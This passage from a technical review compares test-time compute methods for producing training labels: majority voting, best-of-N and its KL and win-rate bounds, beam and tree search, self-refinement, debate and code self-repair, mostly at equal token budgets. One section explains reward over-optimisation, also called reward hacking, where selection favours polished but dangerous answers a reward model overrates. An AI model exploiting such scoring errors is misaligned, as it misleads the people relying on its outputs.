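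This is a problem for developers who use the majority answer as a training label. When the model's most likely answer to a prompt is wrong, drawing more samples makes the wrong label look more certain, so a filter that keeps only prompts with strong agreement won't remove it. Average accuracy can hide the problem because it still rises if the most likely answer is correct for most prompts. When Wang and colleagues isolated questions whose correct answer was not the majority answer, accuracy fell as they drew more samples.

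Newer models may be more prone to shared mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The harm to overall accuracy was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the outcome of the vote among sampled answers was uncertain.

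### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Best-of-N replaces the vote with a reward model. Selection changes the distribution of answers, and researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between an answer's probability after selection and before it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

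$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound is 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.86 for N = 128. This means that selection makes the answers it returns more probable than before by a factor whose geometric mean is at most about 6 with 16 samples and about 47 with 128. The bound only roughly doubles when the number of samples rises eightfold. This slow growth is one reason to use best-of-N for training data, because the selected answers stay fairly close to what the model would write anyway.

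Earlier papers had treated the expression as the exact distance. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, using a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Even if best-of-N returns the better answer every time, the distance never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N gets. The bound is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, as with long free text, but it is loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

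They also bound the win rate, the chance that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh one from the original model, with ties counted as half. It is at most N/(N + 1), since the selected answer has N of the N + 1 chances to be the best. The bound is 94 per cent for N = 16 and 99 per cent for N = 128, so raising it by five points takes 112 more samples per prompt.

Best-of-N uses more compute than necessary to get a high score from independent samples. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one passes a threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, rewind-and-repeat takes 16 draws on average and wins 97 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent for best-of-16. It also moves further from the original model, with a divergence of 2.77. A search that beats best-of-N with equal compute may therefore still lose to independent sampling with a better stopping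 rule, although rewind-and-repeat needs a cap on draws for prompts where no answer passes.

### Why a larger N can make the answers worse

The win rate uses the reward model's own scores, and these can be wrong. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers to a medical question are good, 79 per cent are plainly bad, and 1 per cent are polished but dangerous answers that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-N returns a good answer only if it draws at least one good answer and no dangerous one. The chance of that is

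$$0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

It rises from 20 per cent for a single answer to 83 per cent at N = 14, then falls to 28 per cent at N = 128, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much damage scoring errors can do. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on answers that the original model ordinarily writes. Their coverage coefficient, which is different from the coverage above, measures how hard the desired answers are to sample:

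$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π* is a better distribution that the developer would like to match. If π* consists of the model's own correct answers, and these make up 5 per cent of its output, C is 20. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of π* in true reward by at most

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

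The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection can make any answer up to N times as probable, and so can multiply the squared error by up to N. The best N balances the two, but it depends on the prompt and on quantities the developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method that works from samples and scores falls short by at least a quarter of √(Cε²), which is proportional to ε. Best-of-N can fall short by ε^(2/3), even with the ideal N. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 0.05 instead of 0.01, again ignoring constants.

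This weakness matters less for questions that are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N reaches the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) is not much bigger than the average ratio. If π* is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, every ratio is 1/p, so the largest and average ratios are equal. The weakness is more likely to show up in open-ended tasks, where answers vary in quality by degrees and the best ones are very rare.

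Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is 1. The developer sets β, and a larger value makes the method more cautious.
3. Draw up to N fresh answers, and accept each with a probability proportional to its own value of max(0, (score − λ)/β). Return the first one accepted, or one more ordinary sample if none is.

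In the medical example, let the dangerous answers score 1, the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0. With β = 0.1 and a large sample, λ is 0.43. A dangerous answer then becomes only 5.7 times as probable as before, and the method returns a good answer 94 per cent of the time. Unlike best-of-N, the method doesn't get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, its shortfall matches the smallest possible up to a constant.

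The method draws up to 2N + 1 answers, so a fair comparison gives best-of-N about 2N samples. To reach its better guarantee, the method also needs a sample size of order 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for tuned best-of-N. Ignoring constants, those sample sizes are 100 and about 22 when ε = 0.01. The ideal β depends on C and ε, so the developer still has to tune it.

### The theoretical case for search

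Search has its greatest potential advantage on long answers that need many correct steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling whole answers with sampling step by step, guided by an exact value function, which gives the average final reward of all continuations from a partial answer. The compute needed for whole-answer sampling can double with every added step, while the compute for guided sampling grows only in proportion to length. If a prompt has a single right path of 20 steps, and the model takes each right step half the time, it samples the whole path about once in a million tries. Step-by-step sampling with a perfect scorer could find it in about 40 single-step draws.

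This advantage depends on correct answers being rare. Most questions have many acceptable wordings, and if those wordings together make up 5 per cent of the model's outputs, independent sampling needs about 20 tries on average to produce one, however long the answers are.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove guarantees for beam search that don't require a perfect step scorer, which nobody has. At each partial answer, the program samples N next tokens and uses their frequencies to estimate the model's own probabilities. It keeps the b partial answers with the highest estimated probability, and a reward model scores only the complete answers at the end. The right token at step t has probability 1/C_t. C_max is the largest C_t, and C̄, the product of all the C_t, measures the difficulty of sampling the whole answer at once.

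He and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time unless N exceeds C_max²/16, because some rare tokens are overrepresented in the sample by chance and displace the right path. Their version, CF-Beam, first drops tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold. For an answer of L tokens, its total sampling budget then grows roughly as b L³ C_max, which is polynomial in L, instead of L C̄ for best-of-N, which can be exponential in L.

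The proof needs an assumption called prefix competitiveness. At every depth t, the right partial answer must have a higher log probability per token than any other partial answer, by at least a fixed gap κ. For two partial answers that differ only in their last token, this means that the right token is the model's most probable one at every step. A program that could read the model's probabilities would then find the best answer by always taking the top token, using only the compute needed to generate one answer. This shortcut isn't available in the setting that He and colleagues study, where the program can only sample. But the assumption still implies that the model already prefers the right answer, which may well be false on the hard prompts where developers most want search to help. He and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary. Without it, in some cases a beam of width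 1 loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however large N is.

The assumption also limits the exponential advantage. It requires the right token at step t to be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any alternative. With a fixed κ, the right token is therefore nearly certain at late steps, and C̄ eventually stops growing.

The guarantee also requires far more samples than is practical. If an answer has 20 steps, each with a right token of probability 0.8 and a single alternative, then C̄ is 87, so independent sampling needs about 87 complete answers on average. The gap κ can be at most 0.07, and the theorem then requires about 25,000 samples at every partial answer. That number is sufficient, but probably much larger than necessary. He and colleagues say that whole-answer methods may be more efficient when the C_t are close to 1 and the answer is not too long.

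The result has two further limits. The threshold depends on the unknown probability of the right token, though a practical version estimates it. The final choice among complete answers also adds an error of up to 2√(C̄ε²), which doesn't shrink with more sampling. Search can thus reduce the compute needed to find a rare answer, but it doesn't make the reward model better at recognising it.

### When the step scorer makes mistakes

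Many tree searches score candidate steps with a trained process reward model instead of the model's own probabilities. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) treats this score as the true value plus bias and random noise. Sampling more candidates per step makes it more likely that one is on a viable path, but also more likely that a dead end will score highly by chance. If a search has a 5 per cent chance of losing all viable paths at each step, it has about a 40 per cent chance of having lost them after ten steps. A beam of width w fails in this way only if at least w dead ends outrank every viable path, so a wider beam reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

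Their model assumes that a dead end is final, which is probably too harsh for language models, since they can notice a mistake and recover. Still, reward model errors can affect a tree search at every layer, but best-of-N only once, when it scores the answers.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that small, systematic errors add up. In their example, the scorer overrates every partial answer that ends in a particular letter by a factor of 1 + ε. The error in the final distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant level. To address this, they propose VGB, which can backtrack by deleting text at random, with probabilities set by the scorer. If the final reward is exact and the step scores are off by at most a constant factor, the error no longer accumulates with length, but the running time grows with H³, or H² in an improved version.

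Beam search can fail even with an exact value function, because it ranks partial answers by their average reward rather than by the highest reward they can reach. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which one first step always leads to a tiny reward, while the other usually leads to nothing and occasionally to a perfect answer. The first has twice the average value, so beam search discards the second unless the beam is very wide. With 20 steps, even a beam of 512 is too narrow. Process reward models are often trained on the average result of sampled completions, so they can also favor steps that reliably earn a small reward over steps that occasionally lead to a perfect answer.

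### What correlated branches are worth

The break-even calculation treated the finished answers of a tree as independent, but answers that share a beginning tend to succeed or fail together. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the effect on an average. Take n answers that are each right with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their success rate has n terms of size p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of size rp(1 − p), all divided by n²:

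$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

This equals the variance of the success rate of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent answers. Twelve leaves with r = 0.1 therefore say as much about an average as 5.7 independent answers. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), which takes the formula from survey sampling, notes that n_eff never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.1, even a thousand leaves are worth less than ten independent answers.

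A small tree can easily have a correlation of this size. Suppose the model samples three first steps and completes each four times, giving 12 leaves. Half of all first steps lead to a right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the other half 20 per cent. Two leaves with the same first step then have a correlation of 0.36, and leaves with different first steps are uncorrelated. Each leaf shares its first step with 3 of the other 11, so the average correlation between leaves is 0.098.

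Repeated scoring has the same problem, but more severely. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. In the median setting, treating the ratings as independent understated the standard error by a factor of 2.7, so ten ratings were about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. Asking the same judge again therefore adds little information, although it uses as much compute each time.

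For training data, the formula applies when the developer needs an average, such as a prompt's success rate or the value of a partial answer. If the twelve leaves use as many tokens as seven independent answers, the independent answers give a more precise estimate. The formula doesn't apply directly to coverage. In the three-by-four tree, all twelve leaves are wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. The 5.7 independent answers that the formula treats as equivalent would all be wrong 1.9 per cent of the time, and twelve independent answers 0.02 per cent of the time. The formula also doesn't account for pruning, which changes the success rate and can make a correlated set of answers better than an independent one.

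Correlation can even help a developer compare two branches. The variance of the difference between two outcomes is 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.36 makes it 36 per cent smaller. The shared beginning affects both branches equally and drops out of the comparison, which suits step-level preference pairs. Twelve leaves also have twelve different endings, and a model may learn something from each. The formula for the precision of an average doesn't measure how much a model learns from the texts it trains on.

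## Independent audits at equal token budgets

We can't tell from theory whether a published method justifies its extra tokens on real prompts, because that depends on how varied a model's samples are and how well the model recognises a good one. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who tested methods they hadn't designed, since they had little reason to give the baseline too small a budget. Their audits mostly count tokens and mostly use mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers are easy to check. They cover refinement much more thoroughly than tree search.

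### An audit from 2024

Wang and colleagues, who compared tokens, queries and money as budgets, also tested seven strategies on five sets of questions, allowing each strategy at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 independent answers. Debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, ran six copies for three rounds, or 18 queries. Reflexion has the model judge its own attempt, write down what went wrong and try again. It used up to ten attempts and nine reflections.

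Of self-consistency, debate and Reflexion, self-consistency usually performed best and Reflexion did worst. The exception was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, where self-consistency performed about as well as the other two. Plan-and-Solve, a prompt that asks for a plan before the solution, did better there when combined with a majority vote. But that combination is repeated sampling with a different prompt, so its success isn't evidence for refinement.

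Debate's first six queries are six independent answers, exactly as in self-consistency, so the two accuracy curves coincide up to that point. From the second round on, debate improves more slowly. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of the answers and found that it fell with every round, so the later rounds probably spread existing mistakes more than they produced new candidates.

Tree-of-Thoughts did better, but only with a strong model. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4 with tree search beat all the other strategies by a wide margin, even after the researchers accounted for its large budget. The other strategies stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, the same search fell well behind self-consistency, even with an improved scoring prompt. The puzzle suits search unusually well because it is often clear from the remaining numbers that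 a partial solution is hopeless, but GPT-3.5 probably judged partial solutions too poorly to benefit. A program can also check a finished solution exactly, but the comparison used a majority vote, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done with samples and a checker.

### Matching each method to a measured sampling curve

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, points out that Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so noise could explain many of the differences they reported. Mirzaei reran the comparison with the open-weight model Qwen2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). For each of the six pairs of model and benchmark, every method answered the same 150 questions.

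The two smaller models ran seven methods: a single chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve, Self-Refine (three rounds of criticism and rewriting), two versions of Reflexion, best-of-8 with the model as its own judge, and debate among three copies. The largest model ran all of these except Plan-and-Solve, debate and the original Reflexion. There were 36 comparisons in total.

A shared cap, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, lets methods end up at different costs. Mirzaei instead compared each method with repeated sampling at the method's own measured cost:

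1. For each question, sample a pool of 16 independent answers.
2. For N = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, draw N answers from the pool 200 times and take the majority answer each time. Record the average accuracy a_N and the average cost c_N in output tokens.
3. Measure the method's average cost c, including every critique, reflection and check.
4. Find the neighbouring sample sizes N and M whose costs lie on either side of c, and interpolate between their accuracies:

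$$a(c) = a_N + \frac{c-c_N}{c_M-c_N}\,(a_M-a_N)$$

On MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens per question and one sampled answer used 536, so the matching point is almost halfway between a vote of four and a vote of six. Finding it takes little compute because the pool of 16 answers per question gives the whole accuracy curve. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two points lies slightly below the true curve, which gives the tested methods a small advantage.

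To get confidence intervals, Mirzaei resampled the 150 questions with replacement 10,000 times, drawing 150 each time, and recomputed each difference. With several methods in each setting, one may look unusual by chance. The Holm correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of methods, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

After this correction, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and ten were reliably worse. The other 26 showed no reliable difference, but the experiment could usually detect only differences of about five or six percentage points, so smaller gains or losses may exist. All ten losses came from Self-Refine, best-of-8 with the model as judge, and a forced version of Reflexion that always retries. At 7 billion parameters, the two rewriting methods still lost on both benchmarks:

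| Method and benchmark, 7B model | One chain of thought | Method | Output tokens | Self-consistency at the same cost | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 1,374 | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| Self-Refine, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Forced Reflexion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 87.3% | 1,885 | 92.9% | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
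| Forced Reflexion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 3,206 | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single chain of thought in five of the six settings but used about five to six times as many tokens. Either the rewriting rarely changed the final answer, or it broke about as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones. Self-Refine trails sampling at an equal token budget mostly because sampling would have used those tokens to raise accuracy. Forced Reflexion, however, scored below the single chain on both benchmarks at 7 billion parameters.

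The difference is larger for a developer who has an answer key and keeps every correct answer. On MATH-500, the largest model is right 67 per cent of the time. The tokens it uses for one refined answer would produce about 4.9 independent answers, of which 3.3 are right on average. Some earlier drafts in a refinement run may also be right, but they are likely to resemble the final version closely.

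Best-of-8 lost by 4.9 to 14.1 points on the smaller models and by about 2.5 points on the largest, where the difference was not reliable. Counting input tokens as well made Best-of-8 look worse in every setting.

### A method that never ran

Reflexion in its original form retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged itself right on every question in both benchmarks, so it never retried. The experiment therefore measured a single chain of thought under the name Reflexion, which looked efficient because it used so few tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted its first answer on 77 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 31 per cent of MATH-500 questions. A published accuracy for a method of this kind therefore means little without the retry rate. A developer's data pipeline could likewise report thousands of answers as "refined" when the model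 had never revised them.

### Limits of the 36 comparisons

If the correction covers all 36 comparisons at once, only two of the ten losses remain statistically significant, both on MATH-500: forced Reflexion at 7 billion parameters and best-of-8 at 3 billion. Mirzaei ran each randomised procedure only once, so the intervals reflect variation across questions but not across random seeds, and are probably too narrow. Mirzaei also tested only one configuration of each method, and a different critique prompt might do better.

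A limit of 1,024 tokens per call caused more trouble on MATH-500, where it cut off some long solutions. This hurts methods that rely on a single chain more than voting, which can still reach the right answer after losing a few responses. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions that every method had finished at 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind to a significant lead of 2.7 points. These questions are easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the main one, but it weakens the claim that nothing ever beats sampling.

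Testing on mathematics is the choice that matters most for alignment data, because much of that data has no final answer to vote on. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve an answer gradually. Mirzaei acknowledges that it may well outperform a weaker baseline there, such as one sample picked at random. A developer would more likely compare it with best-of-N under a trained reward model, which this experiment didn't include.

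### Debate as refinement among copies

Debate is a form of refinement in which the criticism comes from other copies of the model, usually with a vote or a judge at the end. It costs more than the number of calls suggests, because every copy has to read the others' answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing multi-agent systems with other uses of compute, calculates how many independent samples have the same total tokens as a debate among K copies over T rounds:

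$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

Here r is the answer's share of the combined prompt and answer tokens in one sample. Each copy reads only the messages from the previous round. With the 200-token prompt and 600-token answers used earlier, r is 0.75, so three copies debating for two rounds make 6 calls but use as many tokens as 10.5 independent samples.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated a published debate experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Debate reached 83.2 per cent with six responses and 83.0 per cent with nine, while a vote over the same numbers of responses reached 85.3 and 88.2 per cent. The original experiment had compared debate with a vote over only three responses, which reached 82.5 per cent, so debate appeared slightly ahead. Matching total tokens instead of responses would have given the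 vote even more samples. In Mirzaei's experiment, debate fell 2.3 to 5.6 points below the sampling curve in the four settings that tested it, though none of these differences was significant after correction.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Models that reason at length before they answer add another option, which is to spend the whole budget on one longer chain. In April 2026, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one chain with five multi-agent designs. They gave each design the same total budget of thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers. They used Qwen3, a DeepSeek-R1 model and two Gemini 2.5 models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set was:

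| Thinking-token budget | One chain | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens it was three points behind, and at 10,000 the designs scored nearly the same.

In the last column, debate beat independent answers with a judge at every budget below 10,000 tokens, which complicates the case for sampling. One likely reason is that the independent workers split the budget, so each chain was cut short when the budget was small. The model also acted as judge, and Qwen2.5 did badly as a judge in Mirzaei's experiment. Tran and Kiela's results favour one long chain over debate, but they provide little evidence about self-consistency because the study didn't test a majority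 vote.

The budgets were upper limits, and the designs used very different shares of them. On FRAMES, one of the two question sets, with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3 averaged 1,307 in a single chain and 4,061 in debate. Debate used about three times as many tokens and scored 24.0 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the single chain.

Tran and Kiela decided that they couldn't match actual token use for the Gemini models, because the thinking budget setting is only a guide and a model may use more or fewer tokens than requested. On MuSiQue, the other question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for a single chain when 10,000 were requested. The visible reasoning came to 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. The visible text also stopped growing at a requested budget of about 1,000 tokens, while the reported count kept rising. Tran and Kiela therefore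 matched the requested budget, the only quantity they could control directly.

The reported counts may still be accurate, because the service may count reasoning that it never displays, but the mismatch means that outsiders can't check them. Methods given the same requested budget may also use different amounts of compute. In debate's best result, for example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and 5,000 tokens requested, debate scored 47.0 per cent and a single chain 41.9, but the reported use was 4,644 tokens for debate and 1,526 for the chain. A prompt that encouraged longer analysis raised the single chain to 45.5 per cent with 2,260 reported tokens.

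In a separate test without a thinking limit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1 per cent as a single agent and 48.9 per cent as a sequence of agents that each handled one step. The sequence did better when the researchers corrupted the reasoning. When they replaced 70 per cent of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the sequence scored 22.5 per cent and the single agent scored 20.0 per cent.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

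Published studies of multi-agent systems use different baselines, and in November 2026 Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined how much this affects their results. The analysis covers 516 configurations from nine studies, including the one by Tran and Kiela. In another of the nine, by Choi, Zhu and Li, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, debate among five copies 71.5 per cent, and a vote of five 74.7 per cent. Debate was therefore more than four points better than a single answer but about three points worse than the vote, which used strictly less compute because it took the debaters' own first-round answers.

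In the wider collection, multi-agent systems beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline. In 53 of these, they did not beat the sampled baseline, though many of their leads over the greedy answer were small enough to have been noise. Across the whole collection, multi-agent systems scored on average 3.2 points below a single greedy answer, 5.1 below sampled baselines and 1.2 below baselines with a matched resource. The last figure comes from only two studies, mostly from Tran and Kiela's, where the baseline was one chain, so it doesn't show that budget matching helps multi-agent systems.

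A baseline can be informative even if its budget differs from the multi-agent system's. If the baseline uses no more of the chosen resource and scores at least as well, the system has no advantage at that budget. To show an advantage, the system has to beat a baseline that used at least as much. By this rule, the system was ahead in 51 configurations and not ahead in 356, while 109 were undecided. Of the 51, 32 came from Tran and Kiela's study, where positive results were concentrated at the 100-token budget. Wunderlich and colleagues also found an average gain of 2.0 points at comparable compute, but their study contributes only two configurations and doesn't match compute question by question.

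These counts can't show how often coordination helps in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Still, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. In 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, multi-agent systems did significantly worse in 171 and significantly better in 35, whereas chance alone would produce about 12 of each.

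Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and reached 56.7 per cent accuracy with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 sampled answers reached 58.1 per cent with 13,982. The difference in accuracy is well within the noise, but the vote used fewer tokens. Debate also ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. Debate can therefore let more wrong labels through when training labels are filtered by agreement.

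Communication should help more when each copy holds different evidence. In a puzzle built to test this, debate scored 18.2 per cent, while a vote of 30 answers using nearly the same number of tokens scored only 1.0 per cent. But debate in which the copies received irrelevant messages from other puzzles scored 24.8 per cent, about the same as guessing among the four options, so debate's lead over the vote doesn't show that the copies used one another's evidence. A single call with all the evidence in one prompt did far better, at 92.5 per cent.

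Newer models have not reversed this pattern so far. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on simulated customer-service conversations. It compared a single agent with a team of three agents with separate roles, and limited the team's output tokens based on the single agent's usage. The team's success rate was 28 points lower on average. In two settings where an earlier rule predicted that a team would help, the team without the limit matched the single agent at best, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median tokens.

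This team had a serious handicap because its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools. When the planner ordered a change to the database, another agent failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. In one setting, changing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against this design than against teams in general.

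### What external feedback changes

Refinement is more likely to help when the model gets outside feedback on whether its answer is right. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop refining, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 75.8 to 89.7 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without the answers, two rounds of self-correction lowered those scores to 74.7 and 41.8 per cent, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 on GSM8K. Using the correct answers kept the models from rewriting right drafts into wrong ones, which they couldn't avoid on their own.

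The higher figures can be realistic for developers who already have an answer key, but then the baseline should use the key too, by sampling until an answer matches. On a multiple-choice question, even blind guessing would eventually succeed this way. The experiment didn't include that baseline, so it doesn't show that criticism is a better use of an answer key than more samples.

Huang and colleagues also found that extra information can enter through the prompt. In a published test of Self-Refine on a writing task with set requirements, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When they put the fuller description into the first prompt, one call scored 81.8, and seven calls with self-correction scored 75.1. The apparent benefit of refinement came from clearer instructions in this test, which is one of the few close to open-ended writing.

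Code is the best place to test external feedback because unit tests can check every attempt automatically. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared self-repair with independent sampling, using the same tests for both. In self-repair, the model saw its failed program and the error message, explained the failure and wrote a new version. The baseline drew the same number of independent programs and succeeded if any of them passed.

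The result depended on how the budget was split between first programs and repairs. On the APPS programming problems, GPT-4 wrote ten first programs and one repair of each, and its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Repair thus worked best when it started from varied attempts, at least one of which might be close to right. Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted every sampled token.

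Better explanations helped more than additional repairs. At every budget, weaker models did better when a stronger model explained their errors than when they relied on self-repair or independent sampling, although the comparison didn't account for the stronger model's higher price. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6 per cent of the time with explanations from human programmers, up from 33.3 per cent with its own explanations. GPT-4 often misdiagnosed why a program had failed its tests.

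More recent work tries to separate useful feedback from the benefit of simply trying again. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns that resampling, format correction and extra compute can all inflate naive comparisons of code repair. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, controlled for the extra attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 programming tasks and had up to eight retries after a failure, always stopping at the first success. Each retry was either a fresh attempt from the original prompt or a repair that showed the model its failed program. The repair prompts added only a notice of failure, the test output, or the test output with a request to reflect. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

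| Model | Fresh attempts | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

With the smallest model, repair from test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than fresh attempts, which was not a significant difference, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

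Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of fresh attempts. The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and the same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-Coder models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small code models, attributes the value of repair to outside criticism based on running the code, not to rereading a failed program. Verma also found that rereading doesn't help, but found no measurable benefit from the test output either.

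Repair looks better with more capable models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independently sampled programs on the HumanEval benchmark. Repair matched or beat independent sampling for three stronger models and did worse only for an 8-billion-parameter one. It also used 11 to 54 per cent fewer tokens. However, repair ran without random sampling, while independent sampling used a temperature of 0.8, so feedback was not the only difference between the two methods. Repair could also stop once a program passed. If independent sampling always drew all five programs, part of the saving came from stopping early, which independent sampling can do too.

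## Experiments on choosing among the same candidates

The audits compared whole methods, which differ both in the answers they generate and in how they pick one. If several selection rules are applied to the same set of answers, any difference in accuracy comes from the rule, and the only extra compute is what the rule uses to choose. Voting takes almost no compute, whereas a reward model or judge has to process the candidates.

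### Counting answers or asking the model to choose

Mirzaei ran this test on the best-of-8 samples from the wider audit. In one version, the Qwen2.5 model that had written the eight solutions read them all and picked the one most likely to be correct. In the other, a program took the most common final answer from the same eight solutions.

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Program counts | Difference |
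|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The model's choice was reliably worse in the four settings below 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the two rules were statistically indistinguishable, but the intervals include a loss of about five points.

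The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On MATH-500, the model's choice differed from the majority answer on 55 of 150 questions at 1.5 billion parameters, 48 at 3 billion and 24 at 7 billion. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the vote was usually the right one. The reported percentages imply that the 3-billion-parameter model was right on only 1 of 28 such questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 2 of 6. A judge has to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote. Mirzaei saw no trend towards that, but six questions are far too few to predict how larger models would do.

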